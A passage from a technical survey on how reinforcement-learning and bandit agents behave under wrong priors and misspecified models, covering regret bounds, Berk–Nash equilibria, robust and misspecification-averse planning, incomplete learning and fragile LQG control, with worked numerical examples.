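The example is less informative about how much an ordinary wrong prior matters. Cai and colleagues use it to show that the relative-entropy penalty in their regret bound correctly does not shrink with time. With 1,000 rounds, that penalty is about 1.8 per round, although no agent can lose more than 1 per round.

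The possible harm looks greater when the error in the prior is measured by total variation. In 2021, Max Simchowitz and colleagues studied misspecified priors with meta-learning in mind, where an agent estimates its prior from earlier tasks and so always gets it slightly wrong. According to Cai and colleagues, Simchowitz's team found that a total-variation error of ε between the priors can add regret of order εT² over T rounds. A sampler draws afresh in every round, so its chance of making at least one draw that it would not have made with the right prior can reach about εT. That draw can change everything that follows and add regret of up to T, which accounts for the square.

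Ignoring constants, an agent could therefore lose 10 units over 1,000 rounds with an error of 0.00001, and everything with an error of 0.001. The relative-entropy penalty does not grow with T, but it is infinite whenever the agent's prior excludes something that happens, even very rarely. The total-variation error from excluding a rare event is small. Both bounds are useful because a designer who estimates a prior from past tasks can easily miss a rare case.

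### Two tests of wrong priors

Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, compared algorithms that learn a transition model under good and bad priors. Their test problem is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent one step along the chain, and the other returns it to the start for a reward of 0.2. Staying in the last state gives a reward of 1. With probability 0.2, the agent performs the other action instead of the one it chose. The best policy is to always move along the chain, but an agent that explores too little settles for the small reward at the start.

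All five algorithms explore through optimism, but to different degrees. The proposed method, POT, adds hypothetical observations of favourable transitions, but only as many as the agent could plausibly encounter. BOLT adds a fixed number. BEB, MBIE-EB and VBRB instead add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar actions. POT, BOLT and BEB are designed to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour, while MBIE-EB and VBRB are designed to be nearly optimal in the true environment, which takes more exploration.

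With an almost uninformative prior and each algorithm's parameter tuned, the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 100,000 runs, was 347.5 for POT, 345.7 for BOLT, 342.3 for BEB, 336.5 for MBIE-EB and 326.4 for VBRB. The best possible total is about 368. Useful prior knowledge widened POT's lead, and POT passed 350 with about a tenth of the prior information that BOLT needed.

Kawaguchi and Araya-López then gave the Bayesian methods a misleading prior that treated every next state as equally likely. They also gave this prior more weight, as if the agent had already observed evidence for it. This reversed the ranking, so that VBRB, previously the weakest, did best and POT did worst. They attribute this to greediness, arguing that the methods that gain most from a good prior do so by exploring less, and therefore take longer to detect a bad one.

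On this problem, protecting against a bad prior reduces the reward by about 6 per cent, measured as the gap between POT and VBRB when the prior is harmless. The loss could be much larger on other problems, because the chain hardly penalises an agent for exploring too much, as Kawaguchi and Araya-López acknowledge. Their wrong prior was also only mildly misleading, since it was vague where it should have been definite and did not single out the best action as dangerous.

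In deep reinforcement learning, a wrong prior is a wrong belief about the thousands of weights in a neural network. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studies Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without a transition model. The agent keeps an approximate posterior over the weights and explores by posterior sampling. Nobody knows how to translate knowledge about a task into a prior over weights, so designers usually pick a normal distribution for convenience.

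If the prior and the other assumptions were right, the exact posterior should work best. To test this, van der Vaart and colleagues raised the posterior to the power 1/τ, where a temperature τ below 1 makes the agent more certain than its data justify. At τ = 0, the agent uses only the most probable weights. They tried five temperatures on four simplified Atari games, with 50 runs each. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game on which they had tuned the agent at τ = 1. A set of these overconfident networks also did better in Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration.

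The weights of ordinary networks trained on 18 tasks had many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted them much better. Switching to a Laplace prior with the same spread takes one line of code, and it improved the scores significantly without any retuning. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks did better still and nearly closed the gap between τ = 1 and τ = 0 in three of the four games. At τ = 0, the choice of prior made little difference.

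Under certain regularity conditions, the influence of a prior provably fades as data accumulate. In these experiments it had not faded by the end of training. But the error was the opposite of the one at the fork. These agents improved when they gave less weight to their own uncertainty, while the agent with the Beta(1, 9) prior needs to give it more. The prior may also not be the only cause. Van der Vaart and colleagues showed that the agent's assumptions about the errors in its value estimates were false on every task they tested, and no choice of prior would fix that.

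### When the correction is a catastrophe

At the fork, the agent loses at most 0.5 when a trip to the right ends badly. Aryal and colleagues tested a wrong prior in a problem where one bad outcome loses 1,000. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of that arm.

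One study compared a greedy Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under its posterior, with a posterior sampler and an infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but it assigns no probability to whether the world is risky and instead plans for the worse of the two possibilities.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent's prior for "risky" | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
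|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | 99% | Posterior sampling | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | 1% | Posterior sampling | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
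| 1% | 1% | Posterior sampling | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the wrong prior raised the greedy agent's catastrophe rate from 0.04 to 0.65. Posterior sampling, which quickly overcomes the dogmatic prior, did not help here. It helps agents that explore too little, and this agent was already pulling the dangerous arm.

Experience corrected the prior in most of these runs, but only through a catastrophe. Until the first one, each pull of the trapped arm made the agent slightly more confident that the world was safe. An agent that pulls this arm 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the reported rate. The median regret of 609.6 corresponds to about 64 pulls, which is roughly how many it takes for the first catastrophe to occur.

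The error behind this result was very large. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm loses an average of 10 to catastrophes, while its ordinary reward is only 0.4 higher than the other arm's. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm has the higher ordinary reward will therefore avoid the trapped arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A prior of 50 per cent would have kept the agent away from the trap, even though it would be badly wrong in either setting of the experiment. The comparison shows that an agent can do great harm if it is nearly certain that a risky world is safe, but not that a Bayesian agent needs an accurate prior to avoid that harm.

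When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent. It pulled the lower-reward arm 99 times out of 100, so it earned about 30 per run where 70 was available. Always pulling the higher-reward arm would have lost only 9.6 per run on average, even counting the risky worlds.

The experiment is a small one with two arms and no states, so actions don't affect what the agent faces later and there are no transition dynamics to learn. A catastrophe is a large one-off loss after which play continues, which makes it easier to learn from than a trap that ends the run. In this setting, the Bayesian agent that wrongly believed its world was safe usually discovered its error by taking a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent in a safe world avoided the only arm that could have given it evidence that the danger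 was absent, and even a hundred pulls of that arm without a catastrophe would not have ruled the danger out.

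## What an agent learns when none of its models is true

In most of these examples, the truth was among the possibilities the agent considered, so the right data could have corrected its beliefs. If all of an agent's models are false, more data can only lead it to the least false one, and which model is least false may depend on how the agent behaves.

### The closest false model

Suppose first that the agent learns from a log of somebody else's trips, so its own choices don't affect the data. A theorem that Berk proved in 1966, which Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, summarises, covers this case. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, whatever weights the prior gave them. For a true distribution P\* and a model P, the relative entropy is

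$$
R(P^{*}\,\|\,P) \;=\; \sum_{x} P^{*}(x)\,\ln\frac{P^{*}(x)}{P(x)} .
$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation x multiplies the odds of one model against another by the ratio of x's probabilities under the two models, so the logarithm of the odds is a running sum. Its average step is the difference between the two models' relative entropies. The odds in favor of the closer model therefore grow exponentially.

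If the true p at the fork is 0.8 and the agent considers only 0.3 and 0.45, the relative entropies are about 0.53 and 0.26. After 20 logged trips, the odds are typically about 250 to 1 in favour of 0.45. The agent is almost certain of a false model and goes left. Its certainty reflects only how the two models compare with each other, not whether either is accurate.

The posterior may not settle if two models are equally close to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent is practically certain of one of the two values. But as the tosses continue, heads and tails keep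 overtaking each other, and the agent keeps switching between near-certainty in 1/4 and near-certainty in 3/4.

An agent with a false model can still learn the important part correctly. In one of Ghosh's examples, each value in a process depends on the previous value and a random shock. An agent that wrongly assumes the shocks are normally distributed still correctly learns how strongly each value depends on the previous one.

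### When the closest model depends on the policy

An agent that acts produces its own data, so its policy determines which errors count. Let m(s, a) be the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Esponda and Pouzo measure the distance of a model P from the truth by the weighted average

$$
K(m, P) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\; R\bigl(P^{*}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr).
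$$

A model can be badly wrong about an action the agent never takes without increasing this distance. If the agent changes its policy, the weights change, and a different model may become the closest.

A policy and a distribution m form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is some belief over the agent's models for which these conditions all hold:

1. The policy is optimal if the transition probabilities are the average of the models under that belief.
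2. The belief gives weight only to models that minimise K(m, P).
3. When the agent follows the policy in the real environment, m is a stable long-run distribution of states and actions.

The agent then fits its models as well as it can to the data its policy produces, and that policy is optimal under the best fit. If one of the models is true, the smallest distance is zero, and the agent is right about the results of the actions it regularly takes but may be wrong about the results of others, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

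Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the model class meets some technical conditions. The main condition is that almost every model in the class assigns positive probability to every outcome that can actually happen. The equilibrium policy may have to be random.

### A shop with no memory

Their first example is a monopolist that doesn't realise that today's sales affect tomorrow's demand. Suppose a shop charges either 4 or 5 each day and sells at most one item, which it gets for free. After a day with a sale, the probability of another sale is 0.9 at the low price and 0.8 at the high one. After a day without a sale, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. The shop assumes that yesterday doesn't matter and estimates a single probability of a sale for each price.

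If the shop always charges 4, it sells on 80 per cent of days and earns an average of 3.2 a day. If it then occasionally charges 5, it sells on 68 per cent of those days and earns 3.4, so the high price looks better. But if the shop always charges 5, it sells on only half of days and earns 2.5. An occasional day at 4 would then earn 2.6, so the low price looks better.

The equilibrium lies in between. The shop charges the high price on about 71 per cent of days, sells on 60 per cent of days and earns 2.8 on average at either price. Its estimates match its sales records exactly, so it sees no reason to change. Yet always charging 4 would earn it 0.4 a day more on average, and no other pricing rule would do better.

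Always charging 4 is also an equilibrium if the shop believes that nobody would buy at 5. The shop never charges 5, so its data don't contradict this belief. Esponda and Pouzo rule out such equilibria with a refinement that requires beliefs to fit the data even when the agent experiments a little. With these numbers, though, the shop would learn by experimenting that customers do buy at 5, and its income would fall from 3.2 to 2.8. Exploration can therefore make an agent worse off when its model class cannot represent what it finds.

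False models can also make an agent too pessimistic. In another of their examples, a worker doesn't realise that people tend to lose their jobs when new ones are scarce. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, the chance of a job offer is 80 per cent in good times and 20 per cent in bad times, and firms fire people only in bad times. A worker who turns down an offer has a 50 per cent chance of getting another in that period, but a worker who has just been fired has only a 20 per cent chance. A worker who assumes that the chance is always the same will estimate it to be between the two and accept wages that are too low.

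Learning can settle at these equilibria, but their existence does not guarantee that it will. Esponda and Pouzo show that if a sufficiently impatient agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For patient agents, they show this only for steady states in which the agent expects to learn nothing more. The restriction is necessary because experimenting can have negative value in problems with states, so a policy that is optimal for an agent with fixed beliefs may not be optimal for one that expects to update them.

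### Beliefs that never settle

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and a success is worth 1. Both actions really succeed half of the time, but the agent considers only two models:

| | Probability that A succeeds | Probability that B succeeds | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.55 | A |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.8 | B |

When the agent plays A, the relative entropy from the truth is 0.223 for model 1 and 0.005 for model 2, so the data favour model 2, under which B is better. When the agent plays B, the figures are reversed, and the data favour model 1, under which A is better. The agent therefore produces evidence against whichever model it acts on.

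A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward plays A when its probability for model 1 is above 7/12, and B when it is below. In the long run, it plays each action half the time. At those shares, both models have the same average relative entropy, 0.114, so the data don't favour either. There is a Berk–Nash equilibrium with these shares and a belief of exactly 7/12, but the agent's belief doesn't stay there. For example, a single failure of A lowers the probability of model 1 from 0.5 to 0.27.

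Switching between A and B doesn't reduce the agent's reward here, because they are equally good. The problem is that under every belief it can hold, the agent expects a reward of at least 0.65 from the action that looks better, but the true average is 0.5. If there were also a safe action that always gave 0.6, the agent would never take it, and would lose an average of 0.1 per trial forever.

### A worst case that isn't bad enough

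A robust planner that considers both models gives A a worst-case value of 0.45 and B a worst-case value of 0.55. It chooses B and then earns 0.5. The guarantee for robust planning fails here because it requires only that the uncertainty set contain the true model, and this set doesn't. Adding every mixture of the two models to the set wouldn't help, because B succeeds at least 55 per cent of the time under all of them.

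If a safe action worth 0.6 is available, the planner takes it and still does better than the Bayesian agent. If the safe action is worth 0.52, the planner chooses B and loses 0.02 per trial. Its caution reduces the damage in this example, but its worst-case value is no longer a lower bound.

Learning can make the breach worse. Suppose the planner drops any model whose posterior probability falls below 5 per cent. If it starts with equal odds and plays B, it will typically drop model 2 after about 14 trials. With only model 1 left, it switches to A, whose worst-case value is now 0.8, but it still earns 0.5.

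The planner could notice that its set of models is wrong by checking them against the data as well as against each other. After 400 trials of B, a success rate of 0.5 is two standard errors below the 0.55 that model 1 predicts. But the planner would still need a way to choose an action without a true model.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a criterion for this situation. They describe ordinary worst-case planning over a set of models as "misspecification neutral", because it gives no weight to anything outside the set. Their own criterion also covers distributions outside the set, with the kind of distance penalty that Formenti's players use. In the version that uses relative entropy, an agent with a set Q of models scores action a by

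$$
V(a) \;=\; \min_{P}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[u] \;+\; \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(P\,\|\,q_a)\Bigr\},
$$

where u is the reward, q_a is the distribution of outcomes that model q gives for action a, and a smaller λ means more caution. The true distribution is one of the candidates for P, so the score can't exceed the true expected reward by more than λ times the distance from the truth to the nearest model.

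With λ at 1, B scores 0.43 and A scores 0.33. Both are below the true value of 0.5, so the score is a valid lower bound again. But the agent would now choose a safe reward of 0.45 over B and lose 0.05 per trial. The agent also needs some basis for choosing λ, since it doesn't know how far its models are from the truth.

### Where posterior sampling ends up

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens to an agent that uses posterior sampling when it has two actions and two models, both possibly false. For each action a, they compute the average change in the log-odds of model 1 when the agent takes that action:

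$$
\Delta_a \;=\; R(P^{*}_a\,\|\,P_{2,a}) \;-\; R(P^{*}_a\,\|\,P_{1,a}).
$$

If this drift is positive, data from action a favour model 1. If it is negative, they favour model 2. Suppose A is the better action under model 1 and B is the better action under model 2. The signs of the two drifts then determine the long-run outcome:

| Drift under A | Drift under B | Long-run belief | Long-run action |
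|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Certain of model 1 | A |
| Negative | Negative | Certain of model 2 | B |
| Positive | Negative | Certain of one model, selected by chance | A or B |
| Negative | Positive | Never settles | Both, forever |

When both drifts have the same sign, one model fits better whatever the agent does, and the agent comes to believe it. That model may still lead to the wrong action. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. Model 1 gives them 0.55 and 0.5, while model 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.95, so only model 2 correctly ranks B above A. But model 1 is much closer to the truth for both actions, so the agent settles on it and plays A, which loses an average of 0.1 successes per trial compared with B.

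When each model fits best under its own preferred action, the prior and the luck of the first few trials determine which action the agent ends up with. With the same true probabilities, suppose model 1 gives 0.55 for A and 0.3 for B, and model 2 gives 0.2 for A and 0.65 for B. Playing A supports model 1, so the agent plays A more often, and the same happens with B and model 2. As evidence for one model accumulates, the probability of drawing the other falls roughly exponentially, so the agent tries the other action only a limited number of times before it stops for good. Posterior sampling normally protects an agent from getting stuck like this, but here the exploratory draws end before they produce enough evidence to switch the agent to the other action.

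The example with success rates of 0.5 belongs in the last row, with drifts of −0.218 for A and +0.218 for B. The posterior never stops changing, but its distribution converges, so one can predict how often the agent will hold each belief. The agent's average loss is the gap between the two actions multiplied by how often it takes the worse one.

If the same action is best under both models, the agent always takes it. Its data then come from a fixed distribution, and it settles on whichever model better fits the outcomes of that action. If another action is actually better, the agent never learns this because it never tries that action.

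Permanent mixing and chance selection of this kind can occur only when both models are false. If one model is true, its relative entropy is zero for every action, so the data cannot favour its rival on average.

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. For example, suppose average demand at price p is 15 − 2p, but the firm considers only two models, 12 − p and 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. At a price of 6, the true demand is 3, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first model's 6. At a price of 4, the true demand is 7, which is closer to the first model's 8 than to the second model's 4. The firm therefore switches between the two prices forever. It earns 23 per period on average, while a constant price of 4 would earn 28.

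If the firm instead overestimates how strongly customers react, it can't cycle like this, but it may get stuck at one of the two prices by chance. The cycling also depends on the firm having only two models to choose from. If it could fit any intercept and always charged the best price for its estimate, it would settle at a price of 5 and earn 25.

With more than two models, each model's preferred action has its own drift vector, and the overall drift is an average of these vectors, weighted by the agent's beliefs. If no weighting makes this average zero, the agent eventually rules out at least one model, and the same analysis applies to those that remain. If some weighting does make it zero, all the models may survive, but Dai and colleagues have only sufficient conditions for this. They argue that this outcome becomes less likely as the number of models grows, so an agent with many false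 models will usually end up using one of them or mixing between a few.

### An agent that learns to distrust its models

The agents that use posterior sampling never ask whether their best model is any good. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies one that does. It updates its beliefs about its models by Bayes' rule, but scores each action by

$$
\sum_{q} \mu(q)\; \min_{P}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[u] + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,R(P\,\|\,q_a)\Bigr\},
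$$

where μ(q) is the posterior probability of model q. The number κ measures the agent's fear that its models are wrong. At κ = 0 it is an ordinary Bayesian agent, and as κ grows it approaches worst-case planning over every distribution that its models don't rule out entirely.

The agent sets κ by comparing its models with a much less restricted set of distributions. After t observations,

$$
\kappa_t \;=\; \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{highest likelihood under any distribution in the wider set}}{\text{highest likelihood under any of the agent's models}} .
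$$

If one of the models fits the data almost as well as possible, the ratio stays small and the fear fades. If all of them fit badly, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and κ approaches the relative entropy of the best model divided by c. A smaller c makes the agent more sensitive to a poor fit.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4 as the probability of heads. On each toss it can bet on either side, to win or lose 1, or stay out, and it sees the result even when it doesn't bet. The value 0.4 is closer to the truth in relative entropy, so an ordinary Bayesian agent ends up betting on tails and losing 0.2 per toss on average. For Lanzani's agent, the fear κ approaches 0.081/c. Once κ exceeds about 0.41, betting on tails scores below zero, which is the score for staying out, so the agent stays out if c is below 0.2.

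How the fear grows determines where the agent can end up when all its models are false. If its behaviour settles on one action, Lanzani proves that this action must be one of the following:

- **With a lenient rule**, under which the fear shrinks relative to the average misfit, the agent ends in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had never worried about its models. Dividing by t² instead of t would have this effect.
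- **With a demanding rule**, under which the fear grows relative to the average misfit, the agent plans for the worst case over everything its models consider possible. Dividing by √t has this effect.
- **With the rule above**, the agent keeps a limited amount of fear, proportional to how badly its best model explains the results of the action it has settled on.

The demanding agent can be far too cautious. If its closest model for the coin were 0.59 instead of 0.4, it could safely bet on heads and earn 0.2 per toss. But the small remaining error would still make its fear grow without limit, so it would eventually decline to bet. Under the rule that divides by t, its fear would be only about 0.0002/c, so it would bet on heads for any reasonable c.

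Lanzani's argument for dividing by t rests on two requirements. The agent should earn nearly as much as it can guarantee against every possible outcome, and it should do nearly as well as the best action when one of its models is almost right. For any given decision problem of a certain type, some value of c meets both requirements, but the proof doesn't give a single c that works for every problem. Lanzani also shows that for some problems, neither the more lenient nor the more demanding rules can meet both. The result requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does, so it doesn't cover the example with actions A and B.

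The agent's behaviour may also never settle. Lanzani's main example is a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. Its models don't account for the aggressive policy making inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy, the models fit the data well, so the bank's fear that they are wrong fades and it switches to the aggressive policy. The models then fit badly, the fear returns, and the bank switches back. If c is small enough, neither policy can last. If the share of time the bank spends on each policy converges, it converges to a value at which the bank is indifferent between them.

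The same thing happens if Lanzani's agent can choose A, B or a safe reward of 0.6. While it takes the safe reward, its models fit what it observes, and its concern about misspecification fades. When it returns to A and B, its models fail again. With c at 0.1, its behaviour can settle only at about 55 per cent safe choices and 45 per cent A or B. It then earns about 0.555 per trial, compared with 0.5 for the Bayesian agent and 0.6 for always taking the safe reward. With c at 0.01, the safe share rises to about 96 per cent.

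This kind of fear reduces some errors and increases others. A firm that ignores its own effect on prices produces too much, and fear helps by making it produce less when its model fits poorly. But fear can make things worse for a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers ask more for better goods. That buyer already bids too low, and fear makes staying out of the market even more attractive. The theory doesn't yet cover planning over several steps, because Lanzani's agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and assumes that outcomes depend only on the current action.

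### Regret that keeps growing

For problems with many steps, Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how much an agent can lose when its model class is nearly right. Let ζ be the error of the best model in the class, measured by how well it predicts the value of the next state. After K episodes, their algorithm's regret is of order

$$
\sqrt{K} \;+\; K\zeta ,
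$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the episodes and the complexity of the model class. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and its average per episode goes to zero. The average of the second term stays at ζ, however long the agent learns.

The fork example shows why the linear term remains. Suppose the true p is 0.59, but the agent's class contains only values up to 0.49, so ζ is 0.1. Going left is best under every model in the class, so the agent goes left and loses 0.09 per trip, however much data it collects. An agent could avoid this repeated loss by dropping its models and counting how often each action succeeds in each state. But that is practical only if there are few enough states to visit them all, and agents use restricted model classes mainly because there are too many.

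The linear term may take a long time to matter. For model-based learning, the full bound is of order

$$
d\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{K} \;+\; \sqrt{d}\,H\,K\zeta ,
$$

where H is the number of steps per episode and d measures how many different observations the agent needs before it can predict the rest. With d at 10, H at 20 and ζ at 0.01, the second term overtakes the first only after about two million episodes. Until then, the agent's main problem is a lack of data.

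The algorithm is a modified form of optimistic exploration. Since none of the models is true, Li and Yang widen the set of plausible models by an amount that depends on ζ, so that the set probably contains the best available approximation. The agent then acts on the most favourable model in the set.

This requires a value for ζ, which the agent usually doesn't know. Li and Yang therefore add an outer procedure that tries ζ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, running more episodes each time. While the guess is above the true error, the estimated value of the learned policy should change little from one round to the next. If it changes by more than the guess allows, the procedure stops and uses the last policy that passed the test. The regret bound is of the same order as when ζ is known.

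Earlier bounds of this kind required the best model to be within ζ of the truth in every state and for every action. Li and Yang require only a "locally bounded" error: for every policy, the error must be small on average over the states and actions that the policy visits. The model can be completely wrong about a state that no policy reaches often. Ross and Bagnell's agnostic system identification also averages the error over visited states, but its guarantee depends on how well the exploration data cover the states that a good policy visits.

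The local condition is stricter than it may sound, because it also limits the average of the error's fourth power. If the model is wrong by 1 in a state that an agent can visit at most once in 10,000 steps, and exact everywhere else, the average error is 0.0001, but ζ is 0.1. The condition also covers policies that the agent never uses. One possible policy at the fork is to always go right, so an error about the right-hand path counts in full even if the agent always goes left.

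## When accurate dynamics can be recovered, and whether that is enough

An agent that always goes left at a fork can still learn about the right-hand path by exploring it deliberately, taking advice from someone who knows similar paths, or using data collected under another policy. Each method works only under certain conditions, and even perfectly accurate dynamics do not guarantee a good policy.

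### How much experimenting is enough

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study an agent that chooses a number x in each period, such as a drug dose, and observes a response of θx plus random noise. The agent doesn't know θ. It uses certainty equivalence and updates its estimate of θ by least squares after each response. In their main example, the true θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the best choice of x is θ − 1.

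An agent whose estimate is exactly 1 chooses x = 0. The response is then pure noise, so the estimate stays at 1 and the agent chooses 0 forever. Keskin and Zeevi call this incomplete learning. In 20 per cent of their 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate converged to 1 within 10,000 periods and was still there after 30,000.

The estimate can drift to 1 even if it starts elsewhere. Its error after t periods is

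$$
\hat{\theta}_{t+1} - \theta \;=\; \frac{\sum_{s \le t} x_s\,\varepsilon_s}{J_t}, \qquad J_t = \sum_{s \le t} x_s^2 ,
$$

where ε is the noise and J measures the information collected so far. If J grows without limit, the estimate converges to the truth. If J stays finite, the estimate converges to 1. Close to 1, each new observation multiplies the gap between the estimate and 1 by roughly 1 + ε/J. With J at 6, typical noise of +3 or −3 multiplies the gap by 1.5 or 0.5, and one of each leaves only 75 per cent of it. The gap therefore tends to shrink, while J hardly grows because x is so small.

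Forced exploration prevents this. Earlier work had shown that the estimate converges to the truth if J, the sum of x's squared deviations from its uninformative value, grows in proportion to time. An agent stuck at x = 0 could alternate x between 0.5 and −0.5. The standard error of the estimate is 3/√J, so these experiments alone would reduce it to 0.1 after 3,600 periods. Experiments of size 1/√t would also make J grow without limit, but would add only about 10 to it in the first 12,000 periods.

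The agent needs no experiments if it can rule out the uninformative estimate in advance. If it knows that θ is at least 1.5, it never chooses an x below 0.5, and it learns something from every response. The fork is harder because the agent goes left for every estimate of p below one half, and it learns nothing there.

### When the world changes

A change in θ may not free a stuck agent, because at x = 0 the response is pure noise whatever θ is. When Keskin and Zeevi moved θ slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, 20 per cent of runs still ended with the estimate converging to 1. When θ followed a random walk, about 45 per cent of runs got stuck. Only a steady drift away from 1 helped. When θ rose slowly without limit, the estimate tracked it in more than 96 per cent of runs, because the response grew stronger relative to the noise. Variation in the world may therefore fail to prevent incomplete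 learning even when a similar amount of variation in the agent's actions would prevent it.

A schedule of experiments that is sufficient in a fixed world can also be too sparse in a changing one. Suppose an agent at the fork goes right on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If p never changes, the agent collects 1,000 observations in its first million trips, and the average loss per trip from experimenting goes to zero. But if p changes just after the millionth trip, the agent waits about 2,000 trips for its next observation and about 20,000 for the next ten. If p keeps changing, the agent must keep experimenting at a steady rate, and the average loss does not go to zero.

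Old data also slow an agent's response to a change in the dynamics. Suppose p falls from 0.8 to 0.2 after an agent has gone right 1,000 times. If the agent averages over all its trips, it needs another 1,000 trips to bring its estimate down to one half, and loses 300 units of reward in the process. If it averages over only the latest 100 trips, it needs about 50 more and loses 15 units.

Keskin and Zeevi limit the agent's memory in this way, with a window whose length adapts to the data. They prove that this avoids incomplete learning in both fixed and slowly changing environments, without forced exploration. If the window contains only periods in which x was close to 0, J is tiny and the next estimate is very noisy, which moves the agent away from the uninformative value. This wouldn't work at the fork. A window that contains only trips to the left has no information about p, so the agent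 would still have to go right to learn about it.

### Small errors that are expensive

Even an agent that experiments can learn the wrong things precisely. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control when the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state. In this setting, the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic in the state and the control effort, and the noise is normally distributed. A designer records N trajectories under some exploration policy and uses them to build a linear controller.

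Lee and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a certain excess cost compared with the best controller. Once N is large enough, the expected excess cost is at least

$$
\frac{1}{4N}\,\operatorname{tr}\bigl(H F^{-1}\bigr) \;=\; \frac{1}{4N} \sum_i \frac{h_i}{f_i}
$$

for some system close to the true one. The matrix H describes how sensitive the cost is to errors in the model's parameters, and F, the Fisher information, describes how much each trajectory reveals about them. On the right, h and f are the same quantities for separate directions of error.

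Suppose two directions have sensitivities of 100 and 1, and each trajectory provides 1 unit of information about the first and 100 about the second. The sum of sensitivity divided by information is then about 100. If the designer changes the experiment so that the amounts of information swap, the sum falls to 2. Each trajectory provides the same total information but is about 50 times as useful for control, because most of that information is now about the direction where errors matter more.

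Certainty equivalence means building the best controller for the maximum-likelihood model. Its excess cost approaches twice the lower bound as N grows, so a more cautious method could reduce it by at most a factor of two. The lower bound does not apply when there is little data, and Lee and colleagues note that a fixed robust controller that ignores the data can still keep the excess cost bounded.

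Their main example follows John Doyle's from 1978, which showed that an LQG controller can be arbitrarily fragile to errors in its model. The only unknown is how strongly the control acts on the system. A known number σ sets both the variance of the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ goes to zero, the sensitivity H grows like 2,048/σ^1.5, while the information from a fixed stabilising exploration policy approaches a constant. Making σ 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by about 1,000, even though the sensor is less noisy and control effort is penalised less.

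The result for certainty equivalence assumes that the model family contains the true system. If it doesn't, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the closest member of the family, and some error remains. If that error is equivalent to an error of b in the unknown number, the excess cost is about Hb²/2, however much data the designer collects. With σ at 0.01, H is roughly two million, so an error of 0.001 would add about 1 to the cost. Maximum likelihood also does not weight errors by H, so the remaining error may be in the direction that raises the cost most.

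### Advice about the dynamics

An agent may start with several candidate models of the dynamics. A hospital planning breast cancer screening, for example, might have one model from its own records, another from a national institute and a third from an international analysis. In *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, a 2025 conference paper, Sun, Qi and Shen give a robust agent a list of such models, which they call prototypes, and assume that one of the models is correct.

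Each episode passes through a fixed sequence of layers of states, and the agent has separate prototypes for each layer. In every episode, it does the following:

1. In each layer, it finds the state and action that it has observed most often.
2. It drops any prototype whose probabilities there differ from the observed frequencies by more than sampling error would explain.
3. It follows the policy with the best worst-case value over the remaining prototypes, and records what happens.

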